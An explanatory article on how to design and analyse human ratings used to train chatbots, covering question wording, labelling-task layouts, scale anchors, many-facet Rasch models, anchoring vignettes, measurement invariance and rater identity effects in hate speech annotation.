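> Read the conversation, then compare only the two new responses. Judge them for the person who wrote the last message, not for yourself. You may look things up.
>
> 1. Which response covers more of what this person needs to know to do what they asked about?
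> 2. Which response contains fewer false statements that this person might act on?

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two questions instead of one | A rater can choose A for coverage and B for accuracy |
| "False statements" instead of "honest" | Honesty depends on what the model believes, which raters can't see; Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness for this reason |
| "Covers more of what this person needs to know" instead of "helpful" | Raters can check this against the text without guessing how the user would feel |
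| "The person who wrote the last message" | Everyone judges for the same person |
| "Only the two new responses" | This works like a recall period, because it fixes which part of the conversation counts |
| "You may look things up" | Raters can't judge accuracy reliably from the text alone |

The new version also has faults. A response that says almost nothing contains no false statements, so the second question favours short, empty replies unless the developer considers both answers together. Neither question covers kindness, which matters to someone who is frightened. Raters could also interpret "needs to know" differently, and a rater might count a missing warning as a false statement. A developer could check how raters interpret the questions by asking a few of them whom they had in mind and what they counted as false. The developer would also have to decide how to combine the two answers,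 which the original question left to each rater.

### The same tweets in five layouts

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the design of a labelling task affects the results. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Each tweet received three sets of labels per layout.

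| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A. One screen per tweet, with a box for each label and one for neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D. Up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E. Up to 50 tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

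Across layouts, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied by 7.4 percentage points, and the share labelled hate speech by 6.7. Layout A produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because some people ticked one box and moved on. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Layout A also let people skip a label without explicitly answering "no", and this difference in response options may have mattered more than the number of screens. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the FDA's view that one question per screen is harmless.

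The evidence on question order is mixed. Kern and colleagues cite an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Order hardly affected the figure for offensive language, which was 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% second. In the 2023 experiment, order changed the hate speech figure by only 1.4 points between layouts B and C and 1.7 between D and E. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as clearly significant, with a test statistic of 5.93. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a statistic of only about 2, even if every label is independent, so the difference may be due to chance.

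#### Effects on the trained models

The researchers then trained versions of BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on the labels from each layout. They tested all of them on the combined labels from the five layouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they did not seem to learn very different standards from the different layouts.

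Majority labels for hate speech agreed only moderately between layouts, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.48 to 0.60. The experiment doesn't show how much disagreement the layouts caused, because it didn't compare groups using the same layout, who would also have disagreed. The trained models' predictions agreed better, at 0.75 to 0.84, which suggests that training averaged out some of the random differences.

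#### From hate speech to preferences

These results concern yes-or-no labels for tweets, and the effect on comparisons of chatbot responses could differ. A layout that makes raters stricter about everything would not change which of two responses they prefer. Wording would matter if it changed how much weight raters gave to accuracy, warmth or length.

An experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) varies only the wording of a preference question, though people compare behaviours rather than chatbot responses. One version encourages them to judge by the reward collected along the way, another by how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible, and a third is neutral. The researchers hypothesised that each of the first two wordings would bring people's choices closer to the corresponding formula for preferences, and so produce better training data.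 A clinical developer instead aims to change the question until respondents understand the construct. The two aims coincide only if the formula describes what the developer wants to measure.

The follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts people rated rather than the question people were asked about them, so it doesn't settle the matter either. A developer could run the missing experiment quite cheaply by showing raters the same pairs of responses and randomly asking for the "more helpful" one, the "more helpful and honest" one, or the one they would rather receive. Detecting a change from 60% to 65% in how often raters choose the more accurate response would take about 1,500 independent comparisons for each wording.

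### AI interviewers

Having people interview every rater would cost too much, but AI might make it affordable, according to two proposals for medical questionnaires. Terheyden, Pielka and colleagues (2025), in *A new generation of patient-reported outcome measures with large language models*, suggest letting patients answer in their own words and training an algorithm to estimate their score on an existing questionnaire. Weinfurt and Reeve (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes*, support the idea and propose an AI interviewer that is given the intent of each item. It would talk with the patient until the meaning was clear on both sides, then record an answer on the usual scale.

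For AI feedback, such an interviewer could ask a rater why she preferred response A and learn that she took "helpful" to mean "reassuring". Repeated ratings can't show this. Conducting many interviews would also expose rare misunderstandings. A misreading by 1% of raters would probably go unnoticed in 20 interviews but come up about ten times in 1,000.

The proposal assumes that the AI interviewer can find out what someone meant without influencing the answer. If it asks "Did you prefer it because it was reassuring?", a rater may agree because the explanation sounds plausible. Raters may also not know why they preferred a response, especially if confident wording led them to overlook an error. Weinfurt and Reeve present no test data and call for rigorous evaluation. They acknowledge that a conversation might conflict with the principle that nobody else should interpret a patient's answer,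 but argue that ordinary questionnaires already shape answers through their wording and limited options.

Weinfurt and Reeve also suggest "artificial" cognitive interviews, in which the AI plays a patient with a given reading level and points out confusing items. This works only if the AI misunderstands what real people misunderstand. A model that reads Chinese well might never overlook the phrase that confused the older respondents. GPT-4o also did poorly at picking individual PRISM-X participants' favourites, which is another reason for caution. Researchers could test both uses by planting known faults in a rating task and comparing how many human interviewers, AI interviewers and simulated raters find.

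### Detailed guidelines and the rater's own view

Developers could instead try to prevent misunderstandings with more detailed instructions. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, agreement was much higher among annotators given detailed guidelines, but instructions can also raise agreement without improving anyone's understanding. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which workers labelled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. Their labels became more consistent when they were instructed to answer as they thought most other workers would.

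Even without such instructions, paid raters have a reason to guess what others want, because clients on some platforms can reject their work and refuse to pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine workers as they labelled tweets for misogyny, and concluded that working conditions, the instructions and the workers' own views all affected how they interpreted the task. The study also suggests that something close to cognitive interviews is practical with raters.

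A developer's views can enter the data through hiring as well as guidelines. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% on some tests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly these raters and the researchers. The screening did not obviously make the raters more consistent with one another. The screened raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

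Bai and colleagues chose not to select raters by agreement. They found only about 63% agreement between their raters and Anthropic's researchers, which they called poor. When raters reviewed one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to compare. A developer that dismissed raters for low agreement might therefore lose the people who supplied its most useful conversations.

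Detailed guidelines are easiest to justify when the question has a correct answer. If a response gives the wrong dose of a drug, a rater's personal opinion of the dose is irrelevant. For tone or political balance, guidelines make the ratings measure how well responses follow the developer's policy. Measuring that is legitimate, but the developer should not then describe the results as what people prefer.

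To find out how much the guidelines change the results, a developer could ask some raters which response in each pair the guidelines favour and which they would choose themselves. If the answers differed on 5% of pairs, the guidelines would mostly match what raters already thought. If they differed on 40%, much of the feedback would reflect the developer's policy instead, and the developer could review those pairs to decide whether the policy or the raters' own choices were better justified.

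## Scale anchors and response formats

Two raters can understand a question the same way and still answer it differently because they use the response options differently. One might reserve "excellent" for the best replies she has ever read, while the other gives it to any reply without a mistake. Developers can reduce these differences with better scale anchors, which are the labels or examples that define each point on a scale. They can also correct for the differences afterwards, or ask raters to compare replies instead of using a scale.

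### Labels that require more at each step

The FDA recommends response options that don't overlap and are worded clearly and concretely. Each step up should also reflect a real difference in the construct among the patients who will answer. One of its examples is a nausea question with the options "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Cognitive interviews can show whether patients have trouble finding an option that matches their experience.

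The label at the top of a scale needs care. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had people rate responses from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the rater could not think of any way to improve the response. Whether a rater can think of an improvement depends on how much they know. Someone with no medical training might see nothing to improve in the reply about the lump in the neck, while the nurse saw several gaps. Human raters gave a 7 to a large share of the responses, although a small early model had written them. GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. When two responses get the top score, the developer can't tell from the ratings which is better.

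Labels could instead describe what the person who asked could do with the reply:

| Score | Scale anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The reply does not answer the request |
| 1 | It answers the request, but the person would have to look elsewhere before acting |
| 2 | The person could act on it now, but it omits a step or warning they need |
| 3 | The person could act on it now, and it omits nothing they need |

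Each label from 1 upwards requires more than the one below it. The nurse would probably give the reply about the lump a 2, because it did not mention when to see a doctor sooner. Anyone who disagreed with her could explain why that warning was unnecessary. The scale covers only one aspect of helpfulness, so the developer would need a separate scale for warmth.

Extra response options add information only if raters can tell them apart. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small retest in which people repeated "slightly better" choices less often than "much better" ones, so the researchers tested their reward models only on the "much better" choices. Leaving out close comparisons also removes the pairs that a reward model is most likely to get wrong.

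### Sliders in medicine and in PRISM

The FDA advises against the visual analogue scale, the clinical version of a slider, because researchers can't administer it over the phone, the line may appear at different lengths on different screens in the same trial, and patients more often leave it incomplete. The FDA suggests verbal labels or a numeric scale from 0 to 10 instead.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues hid the score out of 100 so that scores in one conversation would not influence scores in the next. They preferred ratings to comparisons because ratings encourage subjective answers, show how strongly people prefer a response, and can be converted into rankings, but not the other way round. They acknowledged that the slider was more demanding, which adds noise, and that its scores are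 harder to compare between people.

The FDA's practical objections hardly apply to PRISM. Nobody needed to answer by phone, and the score depends on the slider's relative position rather than the length of the line. A bigger problem is that the slider has no labels between "Terrible" and "Perfect", so two people with the same opinion of a response could easily rate it 20 points apart. A 0 to 10 scale with labels only at its ends has the same problem, and it also lets people match numbers they remember giving earlier. Labels at several points along the slider might help while keeping the number hidden, although ratings might then cluster around the labels.

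### Unequal use of the same scale

Suppose two raters score the same two responses from 0 to 100:

| | Response A | Response B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80 | 60 | A |
| Rater 2 | 30 | 90 | B |
| Average | 55 | 75 | B, by 20 points |

The averages favour B by 20 points because rater 2's scores are 60 points apart and rater 1's only 20, which gives rater 2 three times as much influence. If the raters had simply chosen between the two responses, the result would be a tie, with one vote for each.

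Whether that is fair depends on why the scores are so far apart. If rater 2 feels strongly about this pair, the averages contain useful information that the comparison discards. If she uses the ends of the scale for everything, the averages mostly reflect that habit. The developer can tell which is true by looking at her other ratings. Subtracting each rater's own average doesn't help, because B still leads by 20 points. Dividing by each rater's usual spread removes the effect of the habit, but estimating that spread takes many more than two scores.

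In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and one rater's average score was 2.30 while another's was 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Individual raters' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. Raters also differed in how often they declared ties, from never to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

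### The many-facet Rasch model

Statistical models can correct for some of these habits. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed a model for intelligence and attainment tests in 1960, and John Linacre extended it in the late 1980s to tests that people judge. In this many-facet Rasch model, four quantities determine how likely a rater is to choose one response option rather than the option just below it:

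log-odds of the next category = response level − item difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

Suppose a rater is choosing between "agree" and "strongly agree" for the item "This reply is easy to follow". The log-odds of "strongly agree" are the natural logarithm of its odds against "agree", so 0 means the two options are equally likely and a positive value means "strongly agree" is more likely.

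| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response level | How much of the construct, here clarity, the response has | 1.5 |
| Item difficulty | How much of the construct the item demands | 0.5 |
| Rater severity | How high this rater's threshold is for giving a higher rating on anything | 0.4 |
| Category threshold | How hard this particular step is, here from "agree" to "strongly agree" | 0.2 |

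The result is 0.4, which gives the rater a 60% chance of choosing "strongly agree" over "agree". For a more lenient rater with a severity of −0.6, the result is 1.4 and the chance is 80%. Software estimates the values by finding those that make the recorded ratings most probable.

This is possible only if raters' work overlaps. Kennedy, von Vacano and colleagues (2020), in slides for a talk on *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, describe batches of comments in which each batch has its own three raters. If one batch gets higher scores, nobody can tell whether its comments are more extreme or its raters are more lenient. The developer therefore needs some responses that many raters judge, called linking responses.

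The model corrects for severity but not for the unequal spread in the example above. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) points out that the model assumes all raters are equally consistent and each rater's severity stays constant. The paper's extension lets raters differ in how sharply they distinguish between levels. It also lets a score depend on what the rater judged just before, which could matter if a mediocre chatbot reply looks better after a terrible one.

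### What comparisons remove and what they lose

Severity cancels out when one rater compares two responses on the same item:

(level of A − difficulty − severity − threshold) − (level of B − difficulty − severity − threshold) = level of A − level of B

When a rater compares two responses, her severity cancels out only if it is the same for both. A strict rater and a lenient rater should then make the same choice, apart from chance. The difference that remains corresponds to the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. This is a strong argument for comparisons, but if a rater is stricter about replies that contain emoji, her strictness still affects her choice when only one reply contains them.

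Comparisons also have no zero point, so they don't show how good a response is in absolute terms. Under the formula, raters choose the better of two terrible responses, at levels −3 and −2, as often as the better of two excellent ones, at 2 and 3. The developer could supply a zero point by asking whether the chosen response is acceptable, or by including responses of known quality in the comparisons.

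### Measuring hate speech on a single scale

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe probably the fullest use of this approach for labelling text. They began with a theory of hate speech as a spectrum of eight levels: counterspeech, supportive speech, neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They chose example comments for each level as a shared reference set. About 11,000 American crowd workers then each rated 26 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, including six from the reference set. Four workers rated each comment outside the reference set.

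The workers answered ten items about each comment that targeted an identity group. The model estimated how difficult each item was, meaning how hateful a comment had to be before workers gave it higher ratings on that item.

| Item | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 |
| Disrespect | −2.26 |
| Attacks rather than defends the group | −1.10 |
| Insult | −0.94 |
| Presents the group as inferior | −0.51 |
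| Dehumanisation | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 |
| Hate speech (yes, no or unclear) | 0.86 |
| Call for violence | 2.22 |
| Call for genocide | 3.11 |

A comment at level 1 would therefore usually count as insulting but not as a call for violence. The order matched Kennedy and colleagues' prediction, which supports the scale's validity. Workers' agreement on the single hate speech item explained only 36% of the variation in the final scores, so the other items added a good deal of information.

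The reference comments gave less support to the theory. Their average scores rose from level to level, but the scores for hostility and dehumanisation were close, as were those for violence and genocide. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives a later version of the theory with only seven levels. It omits bias and places supportive speech, rather than counterspeech, furthest from hate. That placement fits the example comments in the 2020 paper, where a supportive comment scored −2.99 and a counterspeech comment scored −0.82.

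#### Merged response options

Most items had five options, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Kennedy and colleagues merged some options because workers had trouble distinguishing between them consistently, which reduced the range of total scores from 0–38 to 0–32. The researchers considered the options too subjective and suggested clearer ones, particularly for the items on violence and genocide. Whether a comment calls for mass killing is a yes-or-no question, so it is hard to say what "strongly agree" adds to "agree".

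Category thresholds can reveal a response option that doesn't work as intended. Suppose an item has the options 0, 1 and 2, with a threshold of 0.5 for the step from 0 to 1 and −0.5 for the step from 1 to 2. Because the second step is easier than the first, option 1 is never the most likely answer, whatever the comment's level. The developer would then reword the options or merge two of them.

#### Severity and excluded raters

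In this study, a severe rater is someone who rarely calls anything hateful. Two raters with different severities should give the same comment different ratings, so Kennedy and colleagues argue that each rater's consistency matters, rather than agreement between raters. They also trained AI models to predict the ratings using each rater's severity as an input, which a standard reward model doesn't receive. But the severity estimates are relative to other raters, so if all the raters overlooked coded insults, the estimates would show their shared severity as normal.

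The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94. Before the final analysis, the researchers removed 31.6% of the workers, some because their answers were too random or too uniform to fit the model. Sachdeva and colleagues explain that users of Rasch models look for data that fit the model rather than a model that fits the data. Checking workers' answers for fit catches careless workers, but it could also remove someone with an unusual and sincere view of hate speech. The FDA doesn't endorse any particular psychometric model and reviews the evidence for using a model in each case.

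The model assumes that all items reflect one underlying quality, so it would suit clarity better than overall helpfulness, which is probably a composite. Items for clarity could range from "I can tell what the reply recommends" to "A ten-year-old could follow it".

### Vignettes for helpfulness

Anchoring vignettes are another way to correct for differences in how people use a scale. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people as well as themselves. Gary King and colleagues proposed the method in a 2004 paper on comparing survey answers between countries. People in China had reported more say in government than people in Mexico, even though Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked respondents to rate vignettes about people with different amounts of say. When they compared each person's self-rating with that person's vignette ratings, Mexico ranked above China.

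A developer could use the same method for helpfulness by asking each rater, before starting work, to score three replies to one question. For example, the question could come from a user who moved out six weeks ago and whose landlord won't return her deposit.

| Vignette | What the reply contains | Rater 1's score | Rater 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sympathy, and advice to be patient | 40 | 10 |
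| Middle | Advice to write to the landlord and set a deadline | 60 | 30 |
| High | The same advice, plus what evidence to keep and where to complain if the landlord refuses | 85 | 60 |

Suppose the raters then give a new reply 70 and 45. The scores are 25 points apart, but both raters place the reply at or just below the midpoint between the middle and high vignettes, so the developer can treat the two judgements as nearly the same.

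One of the two assumptions behind this correction is response consistency, which means that a rater uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for everything else. It would fail if she recognised the vignettes as a test and scored them more carefully. The assumption is more plausible for raters of AI responses than for King's respondents, who judged themselves as well as strangers, because raters of AI responses judge text in both cases.

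The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of helpfulness in each vignette. A rater who works in housing law might notice that the high vignette recommends the wrong office and score it below the middle one. If many raters reverse the order, the developer should replace the vignette. Even if raters put the vignettes in the expected order, the assumption may not hold, since they could still disagree about how much better the high vignette is.

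Kennedy's reference comments serve a similar purpose, but the model estimates a rater's severity from all of their work rather than only from a few examples. Vignettes are simpler and would suit a developer whose raters answer only one question, but they would take up some of each rater's time, and the developer might need a new set for each kind of request.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

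If ratings and comparisons measure the same preference, they should usually favour the same response. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of responses. Thirteen crowd workers rated individual responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined the answers of three workers in each format.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% |
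| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the comparison gave a winner | 27.5% |
| Only the ratings gave a winner | 17.5% |
| The formats favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Chance would have produced about 33%, so kappa is 0.11. But three quarters of the disagreements involved a tie in one format, and when both formats gave a winner, the winner was the same for 66% of pairs.

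Differences between people could explain much of the disagreement, because separate groups used the two formats. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a single worker's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons would be 63.1%. Agreement should be higher when both sides combine three workers' answers, so the format may still have an effect, but the 60% disagreement figure exaggerates it.

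Another of their tests supports this. Workers used the same 1 to 7 scale to rate both responses side by side, and the results disagreed with the separate ratings for 58% of pairs. Either seeing two responses together changes how people rate them, or any two rounds of rating would differ about this much. Asking the same people to use each format twice would distinguish these explanations. In PRISM-X, which came closer to this design, participants' ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

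GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the comparisons, so differences between raters can't explain why the two also disagreed on 58% of pairs. However, the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses. Its ties in comparisons therefore reflect sensitivity to order rather than a judgement that the responses were equally good.

Response format also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses to each request. When people compared the results with a reference model's responses, the ratings-trained version won 5.3 percentage points more often than the original model, and the comparison-trained version 11.2 points more often. When people rated responses instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points,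 respectively. The researchers concluded that each evaluation format favours models trained with the same format. The comparison results support this, but with 553 requests, the 0.7-point gap in the ratings results could easily be chance.

#### Lawyers' scores and comparisons

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same pool of experts for both formats. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers favoured the answer intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but their rubric scores favoured it in only 54.2% of pairs. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

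The better answers were usually longer, however. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have favoured the intended answer about 56% of the time, hardly more often than with the rubric. Length may have affected the rubric scores too. Because a thorough legal answer often has to be long, correcting for length could also remove some real differences in quality.

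The study compared pairwise choices with a long list of criteria rather than with a single overall rating, so it doesn't replicate Bansal's experiment. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, which suggests that many criteria did not distinguish between the levels of quality. The rubric still recorded which points an answer had missed, unlike a lawyer's choice between two answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that experts could use the rubric to guide their comparisons, which might also draw their attention away from length.

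## Whether different raters use the instrument in the same way (invariance)

Correcting for severity makes scores from strict and lenient raters comparable only if all the raters are judging the same quality. Suppose younger raters judge a reply's clarity by how simple its words are, and older raters judge it by how well it is organised. A severity correction could give both groups the same average score even though the scores still meant different things.

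An instrument has measurement invariance if, at the same level of the construct, the chance of each answer does not depend on which group the person answering belongs to. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, which Meredith published in 1993. In a depression questionnaire, the groups consist of patients, who each have a level of depression, whereas in AI feedback the groups consist of raters, and the clarity or accuracy being measured belongs to the responses they rate. An invariant instrument would therefore give a response the same scores on average, whichever group rated it.

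### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers often test invariance with a one-factor model, in which one construct, ξ, influences every item:

score on item i = αi + λi × ξ + error

The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of the construct. The intercept α is the expected score when the construct is at zero. The table gives invented values for four groups of raters who score the item "I could follow this reply" from 0 to 10. The unclear reply has a clarity of 1 and the clear reply a clarity of 5.

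| Group | α | λ | Score for the unclear reply | Score for the clear reply | Invariance with group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | Metric |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Configural |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | None |

Configural invariance requires only that the same items reflect the construct in each group. Group 4 fails because its answers have nothing to do with clarity. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a difference between two replies is the same size in each group. Group 3 fails because it puts the replies 2 points apart, while groups 1 and 2 put them 4 points apart. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Groups 1 and 2 don't meet this requirement because group 2 rates everything a point higher, so a developer can't compare one chatbot's average from group 1 with another chatbot's average from group 2.

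Equal averages don't prove invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, on which human averages are often close to the middle. Some items are reverse-scored, so a language model that gives the same answer to every question can also average near the middle, whether or not it has a personality.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item. Uniform DIF means that one group gives higher answers at every level of the construct, as group 2 does. With non-uniform DIF, the gap depends on the level, as it does for group 3, which scores the unclear reply 0.5 points lower than group 1 does but the clear reply 2.5 points lower.

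AI developers have an advantage over clinical researchers when they test for DIF, because they can give two groups of raters the same response. Clinical researchers can't find a man and a woman known to be equally depressed, so they have to estimate depression from the other items in the questionnaire.

### Crying as a symptom of depression

Stover, McLeod and colleagues (2019), in *State of the psychometric methods*, tested 51 depression items on 825 people, about half of them women. They used all the items to estimate average depression for each sex, then checked whether men and women with the same level of depression answered each item alike. On three items, two about crying and one about disliking one's body, women gave higher answers than equally depressed men (uniform differential item functioning, or DIF).

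Content experts thought there was a real reason for the difference in crying and recommended excluding those items. The developers of the official 28-item version also removed all three. Stover and colleagues advise removing an item with DIF as long as the questionnaire still covers the construct. A developer who needs the item can keep it and check how much it distorts total scores. Scoring men and women differently is less attractive because separate scoring rules become hard to maintain as the questionnaire changes.

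An older questionnaire still contains a crying item. *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, a review of that questionnaire, reports that even the most depressed men usually score 1 point on the item, while the most depressed women tend to score 2 or 3. The review recommends removing the item and recalculating the norms, the typical scores used for comparison.

This method finds only items that differ from the rest. If most of a questionnaire's items exaggerated women's depression, the estimate of their average depression would be too high, and the few fair items might look faulty. Statistics alone are therefore not enough. The FDA recommends including all relevant groups while developing an instrument, interviewing people if concerns remain, and using DIF tests to find out how large any difference is. The company still has to judge whether the difference is large enough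 to make the scores hard to interpret.

### Severity, readings and values

Two groups of raters may disagree about a response because one group rates more harshly, because they read the question differently, or because they want different things from a chatbot, and each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different severity | One group gives lower scores to every reply | Correct the scores, or use comparisons |
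| Different readings | One group takes "helpful" to mean informative, the other takes it to mean supportive | Rewrite the question |
| Different values | Both groups agree that A is more accurate and B is warmer, but disagree about which matters more | Keep both views, and decide whom the chatbot should serve |

Ghafouri and colleagues similarly distinguish how people read a question from what they value. They suggest that personalising a chatbot may be appropriate if people's values differ, but that the developer should fix the instrument if people only understood the question differently.

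Comparisons remove the effect of a rater's general severity, but not every difference between raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one rater picked the item labelled A in 52.8% of comparisons and another did so in 70.0%. Some of that gap may come from how often each rater declared a tie.

#### Two groups and a coin toss

Suppose response A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 for accuracy and 2 for warmth. One group of raters gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2. The other group reverses these weights.

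| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy group | 1.6 | 0.4 | 77% |
| Warmth group | 0.4 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Equal numbers of both | – | – | 50% |

The shares come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a difference of 1.2 in either direction. If the developer pools the choices, A and B get equal rewards, as if no rater had a preference. If the accuracy group instead makes up 60% of the raters, A wins 55% of comparisons and gets a reward about 0.2 higher. Training would then favour replies like A for everyone, including the 40% of people who usually prefer B.

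The developer could find out whether the raters have lasting preferences by asking them to compare A and B again. In this example, a rater would contradict her own earlier choice 36% of the time, but two randomly chosen raters would disagree 50% of the time. If everyone were choosing at random, both figures would be 50%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the gap between the two rates is always half the persistent disagreement, defined as the variance in raters' average answers when A counts as 1 and B as −1. About 90 repeated comparisons would usually be enough to tell 36% from 50%.

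This check works only if the dataset records who made each choice. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that raters labelling a set of texts drew the boundaries between neighbouring emotions differently, even after adjusting for how many emotions each rater tended to mark. Anyone who receives the labels without rater identifiers cannot tell whether raters differed in this way.

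#### Telling values from readings

Repeated comparisons still can't show why the second group prefers B. Its members might value warmth more than accuracy, or they might share the first group's values but take "more helpful" to mean "more supportive". In both cases, 23% of them choose A, both initially and when asked again a week later. Comparisons of many more responses would help the developer estimate the 0.8 and 0.2 better, but would not show whether these weights came from the raters' values or from their reading of the question.

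The developer needs answers to other questions about the same pair:

| Question | If values differ | If readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is more accurate? | Both groups usually choose A | Both groups usually choose A |
| Which reply is warmer? | Both groups usually choose B | Both groups usually choose B |
| Which reply is more helpful? | 77% and 23% choose A | 77% and 23% choose A |
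| Which reply should the user receive? | 77% and 23% choose A | 77% of both groups choose A |

The last question separates the two explanations because it doesn't use the disputed word. The developer should ask each rater only one of the questions, assigned at random within each group, so that nobody adjusts one answer to fit another. "Should receive" could also be ambiguous, so interviewing a few raters from each group would be sensible too.

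Records of how raters read also provide evidence about whether they use the instrument in the same way. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow which parts of each response raters read before choosing. Reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement in that dataset, so skipped text was probably not the main cause of disagreement there. Such records cannot show what a rater took "helpful" to mean.

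### Comments about a rater's own group

In hate speech research, the groups of raters are often racial or religious. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, asked whether people rate comments about their own group differently. They used the dataset that Kennedy and colleagues had built by having raters answer ten items about each comment and fitting a many-facet Rasch model to the answers.

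Two comments, each rated by more than 50 people, illustrate the pattern. Black raters found an abusive comment about a Black woman more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. Women found a comment about female comedians more insulting than men did, though both generally agreed that it was not hate speech. A single yes-or-no question about hate speech would not have shown this difference between women and men.

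For the main analysis, the researchers estimated each rater's severity twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. They could do this for 4,276 raters. The median Black rater's odds of choosing the next more hateful option were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for comments about white people, after allowing for how hateful the comments were. A 50% chance of choosing the higher option for a comment about white people would become 59% for an equally hateful comment about Black people. For the median white rater, the odds were 0.97 times as high, which is almost no difference.

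Opinions varied widely within both groups, and most individual raters showed no statistically significant difference. The analysis included an average of about six comments per person, so the test could detect only large differences. Liberals, women, non-religious people and queer people were also relatively more sensitive to comments about Black people. Income and education made no significant difference.

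A third analysis covered eight racial groups. In most of them, raters were more sensitive to comments about their own group, and the effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. It was not significant for Latinx raters, even though they supplied many ratings. The raters also decided which group each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately.

Sachdeva and colleagues call the pattern "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because "bias" implies a correct answer that somebody missed. Severity estimates are only relative, so they can't show whether Black raters overreact to comments about Black people or white raters underreact.

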